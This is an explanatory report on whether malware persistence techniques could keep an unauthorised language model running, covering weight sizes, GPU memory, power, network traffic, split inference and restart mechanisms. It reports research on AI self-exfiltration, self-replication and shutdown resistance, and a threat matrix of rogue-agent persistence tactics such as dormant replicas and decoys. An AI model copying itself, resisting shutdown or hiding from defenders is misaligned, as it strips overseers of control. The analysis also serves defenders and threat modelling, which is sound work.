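# Malware persistence methods and whether they could keep a large language model running unnoticed

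## What persistence is, and why a language model is an unusual thing to keep running

In computer security, persistence is any way an intruder's program or access survives a restart, a changed password or a partial clean-up. The methods, which analysts have documented in detail, include entries in a computer's list of start-up tasks, software that alters what the operating system reports, code in the chips that start the machine, and misuse of tools that administrators have already installed. Almost everything intruders have protected this way has been small. A typical spying tool takes up a few megabytes and does nothing for most of the day.

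A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is very different from most malware. It can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, needs expensive processors, and uses a lot of electricity while it runs. AI safety researchers still worry that such a model might keep running on computers without authorisation, either because a criminal installed it or because the model, given tools and a goal, copied itself there. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on how many of the older persistence methods still work for such a large program.

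### The parts of an intrusion

Most of the terms used here come from a recent espionage case. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped one of the victims respond and describes the attack in *Malware Analysis Report BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025). Intruders sponsored by the Chinese state gained access to that organisation's internal network in April 2024 and uploaded a program called BRICKSTORM to the server that managed the organisation's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. They also broke into a login server and took cryptographic keys from it, and they kept using BRICKSTORM until at least 3 September 2025, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers are using stealthy and resilient Brickstorm malware*.

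BRICKSTORM was the intruders' foothold, meaning the small program or stolen access that lets an intruder return to a machine. The payload is whatever the foothold exists to run, such as a spying tool, a cryptocurrency miner or, in this report, a language model. In espionage the same file often does both jobs. Other intruders separate them with a loader, a small program that only fetches and starts the payload. A loader can stay tiny however large the payload grows, so it is the obvious candidate for anyone trying to apply existing persistence methods to a language model.

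Persistence is separate from stealth, which means avoiding notice, though the two are easy to confuse. BRICKSTORM had both. It is persistent because it checks on itself and reinstalls or restarts after a disruption, according to a CISA report quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*. EPA, the US environmental regulator, warned water utilities that it can also conceal its communications in encrypted pathways inside the victim's network, which is a form of stealth. A program can have either property without the other. Extortion software that displays its demand again after every reboot is persistent but not stealthy. A spying tool that runs only in working memory may go unnoticed but disappears when the machine loses power.

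Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The BRICKSTORM intruders had more than sixteen months of access, far longer than usual. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by the security firm Mandiant (2026), put the global median dwell time in the firm's 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who settle on edge devices, the equipment at the border of a network, which typically lacks standard monitoring. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true median could be longer. Long stays therefore tend to happen on machines that nobody monitors, but edge devices such as firewalls and routers rarely have the hardware to run a large language model.

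### The public catalogue of attacker techniques

Defenders describe intrusions using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a free catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE built the first version in 2013 for exercises on its own network and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as a short-term goal of the attacker and a technique as a means of reaching it. The edition announced in October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business computers and cloud services. MITRE bases the entries on real-world observations, so a method missing from the catalogue may still work.

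MITRE defines persistence, one of the tactics, as keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Many persistence techniques start a program automatically, but others keep access without any malicious program. For example, an intruder who creates an extra user account can come back next month without leaving anything installed. That may be enough for a spy, but a language model has to be running to do any work, and an account only gives it a place from which to start again.

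Avoiding notice has a separate heading, which older reports call defence evasion. In the April 2026 edition, MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Stealth now covers only blending in with legitimate activity or reducing the signals that defenders could observe, while leaving their security tools intact. Some techniques serve more than one goal. For instance, MITRE notes that hijacking the way an operating system runs programs can provide persistence as well as concealment.

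MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) classifies the heavy use of someone else's machine as a technique under the Impact tactic, which covers harm to the victim's systems and data. The best-known form is cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the more specific entry on stolen computing power, recommends that defenders look for sustained, resource-intensive processes. It also warns that preventive controls do not easily stop this abuse because it relies on ordinary features of the system, which leaves defenders relying mostly on detection.

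An unauthorised language model would belong under all of these headings. An intruder could solve persistence completely, with a loader that comes back after every reboot, and still lose the model within a day because someone noticed that the machine had become slow.

### Weights, inference and GPU memory

A trained language model consists mainly of files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The software turns the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and arrives at a likely next word or piece of a word. It adds this to the text and repeats the process, so a page of output takes many hundreds of passes.

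Each pass has to read a large share of the weights, and reading them from disk every time would be very slow. Operators therefore usually load the weights into the fast memory on a graphics processor (GPU). GPUs were first made for drawing images, and they suit language models because they do many multiplications at once.

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which is more than ten thousand times the size of a five-megabyte spying tool. That is a small model by the standards of the leading developers. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the files but reduces the model's quality somewhat. A model can also run from ordinary memory on an ordinary processor, but more slowly.

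### Four requirements for staying

"Staying on a machine" covers several things that can fail separately. For a program to keep running where its operator has no permission to run it, four conditions have to hold:

- Restart: something must start the program again after a reboot, a crash or a deliberate stop.
- Files: the program's files must survive on the machine, or somewhere from which the machine can fetch them again.
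- Hardware: a machine that can run the program must have the capacity free.
- Notice: nobody with the power to stop the program may notice it.

These conditions apply in the same way whether a person or an AI system did the installing.

For a small spying tool, only the first of these conditions takes much effort to meet. Its file is small enough that an intruder can keep spare copies, any working computer can run it, and it does not slow the owner's own work. Security scanners still catch many such tools, and others are exposed by the connections they make, but their use of resources does not give them away.

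A language model is no harder to restart than the spying tool, since the same few lines that start a small program can start a large one. The other conditions all become harder to meet. The weights take up tens of gigabytes, which is noticeable on a disk, and they have to be downloaded again if someone deletes them. The machine needs enough unused memory, preferably on a GPU. GPUs with that much memory are expensive, so people tend to buy them for a purpose, and an owner whose own job fails for lack of memory has a reason to investigate.

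A language model differs most from conventional malware in how noticeable it is. Someone can notice a workload from five observation points: the machine itself, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the network, the power supply and the bill. A quiet spying tool barely registers on the last two, but a working language model could show up at all five. Different people may be in charge of each point, and an intruder who controls the machine doesn't automatically control the electricity meter.

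### Why AI researchers ask about persistence

The question comes from research on loss of control. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which humans can no longer control increasingly advanced AI systems. It considers pathways ranging from gradual disempowerment to rapid self-exfiltration, in which a system copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Persistence on computers matters mainly for the rapid cases, because an escaped copy won't last long if the first administrator who sees it can delete it.

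Evaluators therefore test AI systems for persistence, among other abilities. The evaluation organisation METR first defined the category "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers the abilities an AI system would need to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, includes persisting on a machine, obtaining model weights and obtaining computing power.

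*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a 2026 post by someone who has led cybersecurity at a growing company, is the most direct attempt to put these concerns into the language of computer security. It applies the format of ATT&CK to a "rogue agent", an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with those of its developer or operator and is capable enough to act on them. The post treats the agent as an intelligent insider and groups its possible actions under six tactics, from discovery of its surroundings to persistence. It grades each technique "Full" if agents have completed it from end to end, "Partial" if they have performed part of it, "Theoretical" if the literature proposes it as a possibility, and "Proposed" if it is the author's own suggestion.

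None of the seven persistence entries has the grade "Full":

| Entry | What the agent would do | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown resistance | Anticipate a shutdown and act to survive it | Partial | Sabotage of shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests |
| Command and control | Direct a network of compromised machines | Partial | Near-zero success at building a robust version |
| Automated capability improvement | Do research to improve its own abilities | Theoretical | Basic machine-learning engineering, no reliable self-improvement |
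| Dormant failover replicas | Keep inactive copies that start when the active ones fail | Proposed | None |
| Heterogeneous hardware adaptation | Rewrite its code for consumer-grade or unsupported hardware | Proposed | None |
| Cell-structured topology | Compartmentalise its copies so that one discovery does not expose the rest | Proposed | None; earlier multi-agent tests suffered cascading failures |
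| Active defence operations | Set up decoys against the people trying to stop it | Proposed | None |

A grade of "Partial" can mean very little. Command and control gets that grade with near-zero success, while recursive replication, which the author places under a different tactic, also scores near zero but is graded only "Theoretical". The evidence for shutdown resistance is stronger, but nobody had tested that behaviour against layered defences with people actively responding.

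The matrix is a first version by someone with no formal background in AI safety, and the author does not claim that it is exhaustive. Most of the grades rest on controlled evaluations in which researchers had often told the agent to do the very thing they were measuring, so the author asks readers not to treat them as statements about real deployments. But many of those evaluations were at least a year old, and the author expects current models to do considerably better. The matrix also assumes a misaligned and highly capable agent, and does not estimate how likely such an agent is.

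The matrix also gives much less detail about the resources a rogue agent's payload would need than about what the agent might attempt. Only one persistence entry directly mentions hardware, and it has no supporting evidence. Dormant replicas would not need a free GPU until they became active. The most relevant finding is listed under replication. Agents had set up working copies in simple settings, but keeping those copies running robustly remained a challenge.

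### Two expectations

These facts can support opposite conclusions. One is that the hardware a language model needs makes months of unnoticed work, like that of the BRICKSTORM intruders, implausible. A useful model needs costly equipment that somebody owns and pays for, and its normal operation produces the sustained heavy load that MITRE already tells defenders to look for. Hiding a file or a process does not hide the heat, the electricity use or the owner's missing capacity. A model might still survive for a while on a neglected machine.

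On the second view, this argument assumes too large a model and a machine where heavy use would stand out. Smaller models keep getting more capable, and it is much easier to find a machine for one that fits on a single ordinary GPU. METR has argued that rogue copies could run on rented machines, where the provider expects heavy use. An intruder may not need to bring weights at all, since the entry on cloud services in MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) covers attackers who run language-model queries through a victim's account.

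The two views differ mainly over what has to be kept running, and less over computer security. The first is more persuasive for a large model on a company's own busy server, and the second for a small model or a rented machine whose provider never inspects what runs on it. Which view applies therefore depends largely on how small a model can be while still doing what its operator wants, and on how much memory, power and network traffic it uses.

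## How much memory, power and network traffic a running model uses

From here on, this report uses three published models as examples. All are open-weight, meaning the developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, so an intruder would not have to steal them. The one-GPU model is Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 27 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). The two-GPU model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from the same family, with 122 billion. The trillion-parameter model is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, with about 1.05 trillion.

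Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Some Chinese open-weight models score higher on general ability, but Large 4 is a fair example of the largest models that an outsider can download.

### The size of the weights

The space that a model takes up follows from one line of arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

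At 8 bits per parameter, the one-GPU model takes up 27 gigabytes, half of what it needs at 16 bits. The formula gives 122 gigabytes for the two-GPU model at 8 bits. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI agents copying that model between machines, reports a file size of about 119 gigabytes. Rounding could explain the difference. At 16 bits the model would need 244 gigabytes, more than the combined 160 gigabytes of the two GPUs it ran on.

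At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take 525 gigabytes. The actual 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, and the 8-bit version exceeds a terabyte, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit weights to these values, the software divides them into small blocks and stores a multiplier with each block. Choosing the multiplier is difficult because if one weight is far larger than the others in its block, a multiplier that accommodates it can cause the others to round to zero, losing their information.

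NVFP4 also stores one 8-bit multiplier for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings Large 4 to about 590 gigabytes. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from parts of the model that engineers leave at higher precision. NVIDIA says it kept some layers of its 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 8 or 16 bits because rounding them would have hurt accuracy. The model shrank from 1,121 gigabytes to 352.3, a factor of 3.2, whereas a pure 4-bit conversion would have given a factor of four. NVIDIA reports that the smaller version matches the original on nearly every benchmark, but it was testing its own product.

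There is much less evidence about compression below 4 bits. Volunteers have compressed Large 4 to about 298 gigabytes. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, lists other versions from the company Unsloth that go down to 233 gigabytes, and notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the compression reduces quality. Unsloth labels its smallest file "1-bit", but 233 gigabytes is nearly 1.8 bits per parameter. An intruder could therefore cut the trillion-parameter model to well under half of its 4-bit size, but would not know how much of its ability remained. Even the smallest file would need at least three GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

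### Memory beyond the weights

A running model also needs room for the text it is working on. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, the model uses numbers that it computed earlier for every previous token, called keys and values. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the attention cache or KV cache. Its size is:

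cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation, and heads are parallel units within each layer.

Mistral Large 3, the 675-billion-parameter predecessor of Large 4, has 61 layers and 128 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, according to the model directory ApX. At two bytes per number, each token would add about 4 megabytes to the key-value cache. A text of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, would need 33 gigabytes. At the model's limit of 256,000 tokens, the cache would exceed a terabyte and take more memory than the weights.

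In practice, the model uses a compressed cache that stores 512 numbers per layer for each token instead of 32,768, plus a small allowance for the token's position. This makes the cache slightly less than 64 times smaller. The same 8,192 tokens then take up about half a gigabyte, and a text at the model's length limit takes up about 16 gigabytes. Older models without this kind of compression can run out of memory on a long document even when their weights fit comfortably.

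Estimates of the total memory needed vary. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, allows about 5% on top of the weights for Large 3. Mistral (2024) put the total for an earlier model with 123 billion parameters at 75 to 297 gigabytes, depending on precision, or about a fifth more than the weights alone. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs to run the 4-bit version of Large 4. The two-GPU model leaves about 40 gigabytes free on its pair of cards, and the one-GPU model, at 8 bits, leaves more than 50 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte card.

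A GPU that its owner already uses for other work probably doesn't have 27 gigabytes of memory free, so even the smallest of these three models could fail the hardware condition there.

### Why speed depends on where the weights sit

Modern GPUs multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory. When a model serves a single conversation, the time needed to fetch the weights for each token therefore sets the pace:

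tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Bandwidth here means how many bytes the memory can deliver each second. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights at each step. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are divided into groups called experts, and the software selects a few of these for each token. According to news.at, Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one that it always uses.

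Large 4 had 49 billion active parameters at the time of its preview, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Reports on the released version give 52 billion. At 4 bits, the model would read 24.5 gigabytes per token by the first figure and 26 by the second. The two-GPU model has about 10 billion active parameters (the "A10B" in its name), so at 8 bits it reads about 10 gigabytes per token. The one-GPU model has no experts, so it reads all 27 gigabytes for every token. It takes up less than a quarter as much memory as the two-GPU model but reads nearly three times as much per token.

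The table shows the theoretical maximum speed for three places where the weights could be stored. The GPU row is based on a bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second, roughly that of one A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre card. The larger models need several cards, which add bandwidth but lose time passing data between them.

| Where the weights sit | Assumed bandwidth | One-GPU model | Two-GPU model | Trillion-parameter model |
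|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 2,000 GB/s | 74 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s | 82 tokens/s |
| Ordinary memory in a desktop computer | 100 GB/s | 3.7 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s | 4.1 tokens/s |
| Fast solid-state disk | 7 GB/s | 3.9 s per token | 1.4 s per token | 3.5 s per token |

Keeping part or all of the weights outside GPU memory is called offloading. The model produces the same text, but much more slowly. Suppose an AI agent writes 50,000 tokens during a job, including its reasoning and commands. At the GPU speed in the table, the trillion-parameter model would finish in about ten minutes. If it had to read everything from disk, it would take two days. The two-day estimate is slightly pessimistic, because the software can keep the parts that every token uses in faster memory and fetch only the selected experts from disk.

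Real systems run below these maximums. Spider's Web reports that a team at Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens per second on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Apple rates that machine's memory bandwidth at 819 gigabytes per second. If the team used the 298-gigabyte version, each token would have required reading about 15 gigabytes. The maximum would then have been around 55 tokens per second, and the computer would have reached a little over a quarter of it. The result shows that a trillion-parameter model can run outside a data centre, though it needs an unusual computer. A typical gaming machine has 16 to 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a graphics card with less than 20 gigabytes of its own.

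Evidence on offloading to ordinary memory is weaker. Thunder Compute cites user reports of fewer than ten tokens per second when most of Mistral Small 4, a 119-billion-parameter model, does not fit in the memory of a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The company adds that such speeds would suit an overnight job. It sells an alternative to offloading, so it has a reason to emphasize the slowdown, but the figure is consistent with the formula.

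Offloading therefore lets an unauthorised model run on a wider range of hardware. A machine with a lot of ordinary memory but no suitable GPU could run the two-GPU model slowly, which is enough for some purposes. However, the amount of work stays the same, and it occupies main memory or disk for hours where a GPU would have needed minutes. The owner's other programs share those components, and people quickly notice a slow disk.

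By the same arithmetic, reloading the weights from a fast disk after a reboot takes at least 4 seconds for the one-GPU model, 17 seconds for the two-GPU model and about a minute and a half for the trillion-parameter model. Restarting is therefore not a serious obstacle if the files are still on the disk.

### Power

A loaded model occupies GPU memory even when nobody is using it, and serving software often reserves most of the card's remaining memory in advance for the attention cache. But power use rises mainly when the model is processing requests.

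NVIDIA's H100, the card in the two-GPU case, has a rated maximum of 700 watts in its usual server version. It approaches that level when the model reads a long prompt, because the GPU can process many tokens at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. It tends to draw less during generation, since those units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. An idle H100 with a model loaded draws far less still, roughly 100 watts, though the exact figure depends on the card and how its owner has set it up.

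On those assumptions, one H100 uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day while it waits and at most 16.8 at full load. The two-GPU model uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day while it waits and at most 33.6 at full load, which is slightly more than an average American home uses. A single A100 with a 400-watt limit would use up to 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day. The trillion-parameter model needs four B200s, which can draw about 1,000 watts each and would together use up to 96 kilowatt-hours a day. These figures leave out the rest of the server and the cooling.

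The extra electricity use would be easier to notice in a home than in a large data centre. An extra 33.6 kilowatt-hours a day would double a household's consumption and might prompt a call to the electricity company, but it would be lost in the ordinary variation of a data centre with thousands of GPUs. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running both H100s at full power costs about $5 a day. Air and colleagues estimate that renting them costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. On rented hardware, the bill is therefore a much clearer sign of the model than its power use, provided that whoever pays the bill reads it.

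A model that works for only an hour a day uses little more electricity than one that stays idle. Each H100 uses 3 kilowatt-hours a day if it waits for 23 hours and runs at full power for one. GPU memory use is a steadier sign for defenders than power, because it stays high between jobs while the model is loaded. Defenders also don't need to estimate average use, because a GPU that nobody has assigned to a job should have almost nothing in its memory.

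### Network traffic

A busy language model uses the network heavily for only some of what it does. Its traffic falls into three kinds, which differ in size by factors of thousands: copying the weights to the machine, sending text in and out, and passing intermediate results between machines that share one model.

Copying the weights is the conspicuous part. The times below assume that the transfer has the whole connection to itself, which it rarely does.

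| Model | Files | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-GPU model, 8 bits | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Two-GPU model | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model, 4 bits | 610 GB | 81 minutes | 13.6 hours |

A five-megabyte spying tool would take less than half a second to download on the slower line. The difference matters most when an administrator deletes the payload but misses the loader. The loader can quickly fetch a small payload again, leaving little trace in the traffic records. Replacing deleted model weights means repeating a transfer that could fill an office's internet connection for an afternoon, which gives defenders another chance to notice each time.

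How suspicious the transfer looks depends on the organisation. A hundred-gigabyte download would be much more unusual at a dentist's office than at a company that develops AI, where staff download models from public sites every day. Air and colleagues list this overlap with ordinary work as one of the difficulties for defenders.

Once the weights have arrived, inference generates very little network traffic. The 24.5 gigabytes that the trillion-parameter model reads for each token travel between the memory and processor of the same machine, so they never cross the network. Only text does. An English token is about four characters long, so a model producing 50 tokens a second generates around 200 bytes a second, or 17 megabytes a day. Software that sends every token in its own message can multiply this many times, perhaps to a gigabyte a day, but that is still a lower data rate than a video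 call. A model that works only on files already on the machine may not need to send anything until it has finished.

Agents produce somewhat more traffic when the model is on a different machine from the program that directs it, because that program may resend the whole conversation at each step. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, so sending it a thousand times a day produces 400 megabytes of traffic. Other online activity, such as browsing or downloading, adds to this and looks like the same activity by any other program.

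Traffic volume is therefore most useful for detecting a model when it first arrives. Defenders who miss the first hours cannot count on volume to reveal it later, although they can still notice where its connections go. Memory use on the machine is a more lasting sign, because the model occupies memory for as long as it is running.

### Splitting one model across several machines

If a model is too big for any machine that an intruder can reach, the intruder could try to split it across several. Data centres do this routinely, and there are two main methods.

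In the first method, the GPUs split each layer between them and combine their results about twice per layer. For a model with 61 layers, that means about 122 exchanges per token. Inside a server, special links complete each exchange in a tiny fraction of a millisecond. Over the internet, where a message might take 50 milliseconds, the exchanges would take more than six seconds per token. This method is therefore used only within a single building, and usually within a single machine.

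The second way is to give each machine a run of consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next. For Mistral Large 3, that result is 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, per token, which is small enough that network delay limits generation rather than bandwidth. The model cannot begin the next token until the current one has gone through every machine and back to the first. With eight hops of 50 milliseconds each, a token spends 400 milliseconds in transit, so a single sequence of text cannot exceed 2.5 tokens per second, even if the computation takes no time.

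Inference traffic is usually small, but long prompts produce a lot of it. Although the machines can process a prompt's tokens together, they still have to pass on 14 kilobytes for each token. A 100,000-token prompt requires sending 1.4 gigabytes at every hop, which takes nearly two minutes at 100 megabits per second.

Petals, a system that academics and volunteers released in 2022, showed that inference works when split across computers on the internet. Volunteers each hosted some layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and users got about one token per second. That was several times faster than running the same model on one machine with offloading. A year later, Petals reached up to about six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which needed fewer machines.

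Engineers have since developed ways to get more from slow connections. One is to process many sequences at once, so that every machine has work while a given sequence is in transit. This raises total output but doesn't speed up any single sequence, so it doesn't help an agent working through one long task. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model on the first machine predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single trip. If each trip yields three tokens on average, the limit in the eight-hop example rises from 2.5 to 7.5 tokens per second, which is usable for many purposes. At that rate, the 50,000-token job would take just under two hours.

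Reliability is the bigger obstacle for a model running where it is not wanted, because all its layers must be available at the same time. If the model is split across eight machines and each is up and undiscovered 95% of the time, independently of the others, the complete model is available only 66% of the time. Petals dealt with departing volunteers by having several machines host the same layers, but an intruder who did that would need more machines, each with an owner who might notice. Every machine would also need its own persistence mechanism.

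More recent experiments have avoided the difficulty by using smaller models. Air and colleagues ran a test across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a complete copy of a model that runs on one GPU. Unlike the pieces of a divided model, each copy could keep working if the others disappeared.

### The hardware needed for a fixed ability

That choice was possible only because small models have become much more capable. Air and colleagues' results show roughly how fast this happened. In their test, a model had to break into a deliberately weak machine and set up a working copy of a language model there. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when it was released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). By May 2026, the one-GPU model had succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse (33%). So an ability that a leading commercial model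 barely had was available within a year in a model that anyone could download and run on one A100.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Claude, which had to copy the much larger files of the two-GPU model and worked through different software. But the gap is too wide to be luck.

Comparisons within the Qwen family are less certain. The two-GPU model succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%), considerably less often than the smaller, newer model. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, and the two models also used different software. It is safer to conclude only that the newer model did not do measurably worse on this task, at less than a quarter of the size. Two other Qwen models, with 35 billion parameters each, fit this pattern. The earlier version succeeded in none of its 25 runs, and its successor succeeded in 4 of 31.

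*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an open-weight model on a single GPU could sustain long autonomous work that earlier studies had considered beyond models of that size.

The one-GPU model might also run on ordinary gaming hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the limit for a top gaming card at about 40 billion parameters in 2025, and Air and colleagues note that the model falls below it. At 4 bits its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, so they should fit on a card with 24 or 32 gigabytes, along with the multipliers and the cache. But Air and colleagues ran the model on an A100 with 80 gigabytes, and their results don't show how well a compressed copy would do on a gaming card. If it did nearly as well, far more machines would be suitable, including many in homes where nobody monitors them.

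Meanwhile, the largest open models keep growing. Mistral's flagship had 123 billion parameters in July 2024, then 675 billion, and now has about 1.05 trillion. An operator who always wants the best available model will need more hardware each year, and defenders will have access to the same models or better ones. The falling hardware requirement for a given level of ability helps an intruder only if that level is enough for the job. The one-GPU model may already be able to search a stolen archive for passwords. It probably can't break into well-defended networks, since it failed two times out of three against a machine that researchers had made easy to enter.

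## Scheduled tasks, services and other automatic restarts

The simplest way to restart a program after a reboot is to have the operating system start it. Backup software, updaters and web servers depend on this, so every major operating system has features for it, which intruders also use.

### How each method works

A scheduled task runs a program at a set time, at regular intervals or when the machine starts. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) notes that a task can run under a chosen account, including one with more rights than usual. According to ManageEngine's *What is the Scheduled Task/Job?*, an ordinary Windows user can create a task, but only an administrator can create one that runs as SYSTEM, the most powerful built-in account. Windows can log every new task, and Linux keeps its schedules in files that defenders can list and watch for changes. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral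 Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) suggests looking for tasks from unexpected accounts, such as the one that runs a web server. A malicious task is hard to find among thousands of legitimate ones.

A service is a program that the operating system runs in the background, whether or not anyone has logged in. It can start at boot or at repeated intervals. Installing one usually requires administrator rights, and MITRE's *Create or Modify System Process* (2020) warns that the service may run with even higher rights. Linux also has user-level services, which an ordinary user can set up. Windows keeps each service's configuration, including its program's location, in a settings database called the Registry. Windows also logs new services, and MITRE advises defenders to monitor those logs.

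MITRE's entry on Windows services lists more than a hundred intruder groups and malicious programs that have used them. The remote-access tool MoonWind installed a service that checked every 60 seconds whether the malware was running and started a new copy if it wasn't. Several groups have run cryptocurrency miners as services, and the ShadowRay intruders, who mined on AI servers, used both services and scheduled tasks. The closest parallel to a language model may be LoudMiner, whose service could start a Linux virtual machine, which is a much larger payload than most malware.

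Startup entries are a simpler method, in which the operating system runs whatever it finds in certain folders or Registry lists when the machine boots or a user logs in. An entry for a single user needs no special rights and runs with that user's permissions. As with cryptojacking, preventive controls don't easily stop this technique, according to MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution* (2020). Defenders instead look for a changed entry followed by an unfamiliar program at the next login. Free tools such as KnockKnock, for Macs, list the entries in one place. An entry triggered by a login runs daily on an office laptop but may not run for weeks on a server that people rarely log in to.

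Added accounts and access keys don't restart a program automatically. The intruder logs in again and starts it by hand, or has another machine do it. Creating an account generally takes administrator rights, and Windows can log each new one. Some intruders make little effort to disguise the accounts. MITRE's *Create Account* (2017) records that LockBit 2.0, an extortion program, created accounts with names as simple as "a".

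An access key added to an existing account is harder to spot than a new account because the list of users doesn't change. Linux servers commonly let people log in remotely with a cryptographic key, and each account has a file of the keys it accepts. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) explains that an intruder who adds a key to that file can log in as the existing user. Changing the user's password does not remove the key. Defenders restrict access to these files and watch them for changes. In the cloud, they also have to limit who can edit a machine's settings, since that can be another way to add a key.

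### What has to work after the trigger

None of these methods depends on the size of the program, so they can relaunch a language model just as they relaunch smaller programs. But to run, the model also needs its weights on disk, a working GPU driver (the software through which the operating system controls the card), compatible inference software, enough free GPU memory and time to load.

The loading times in the previous section, such as 17 seconds for the two-GPU model, assumed a fast disk and counted only the reading of the weights. Real restarts can take much longer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed the startup of a small Qwen model with a 16-gigabyte file. The software was ready in about 11 seconds when ordinary memory still held a copy of the weights from an earlier run. After the experimenters cleared that copy, as a reboot would, startup took 138.5 to 201.2 seconds,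 depending on the type of storage.

Even the faster of those two results implies a reading speed of only about 0.13 gigabytes per second, roughly a fiftieth that of a fast disk. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time grows in direct proportion to model size. At 0.13 gigabytes per second, the two-GPU model would take about 15 minutes to load and the trillion-parameter model nearly 80. In its instructions for a 4-bit version of the two-GPU model, NVIDIA warns that a first start takes 30 to 45 minutes. In one measured first start, loading the weights alone took 28.5 minutes, which suggests very slow storage.

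*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) found that on a machine with a fast internal disk, about 90% or more of the start-up time went on work other than loading the weights. The main steps, according to *Foundry* (2026), are starting the software's processes and libraries, setting up communication between the GPUs, loading compiled code, working out how much memory the attention cache can use, and recording sequences of GPU operations so that the software can replay them quickly. If loading the weights takes 17 seconds and accounts for a tenth of the total, the two-GPU model needs nearly three minutes to start.

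Restarting that model could therefore take anywhere from a few minutes to most of an hour. The delay wouldn't stop the model from coming back, but *InstantInfer* (2026) points out that the same process has to be repeated after every crash as well as every reboot. This gives an intruder more reason to prevent restarts. MITRE lists interference with a machine's ability to sleep, reboot or shut down as a persistence technique, but an administrator would want to investigate a server that won't restart.

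### One restart of the two-GPU model

Suppose an intruder has installed the two-GPU model as a service on a company server with two H100 cards, and the owner restarts the server to install updates. The model runs again only if every stage in the table succeeds.

| Stage | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The service entry still exists | An administrator has found and removed it |
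| Files | All 119 GB of weights are available | Someone has deleted them to free space, or a storage drive has not reconnected |
| Software | The driver recognises both GPUs and the inference program supports the model | The updates have changed the driver or another component |
| GPU memory | Both cards have enough free memory | The owner's own job has started first |
| Loading | The memory stays free until the model has loaded | Another job claims it during the wait |
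| Running | Nobody investigates | A monitoring tool shows two nearly full GPUs and no job that accounts for them |

Software failures are plausible because administrators often restart servers to change the software. The inference program also has to be recent enough. vLLM, a free program that many organisations use, must be version 0.17.0 or later to run this model, according to vLLM's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B*. An intruder can bring a suitable version, but it still has to work with the owner's driver. If that driver fails on a server in regular use, somebody will probably repair it soon because the owner needs it too.

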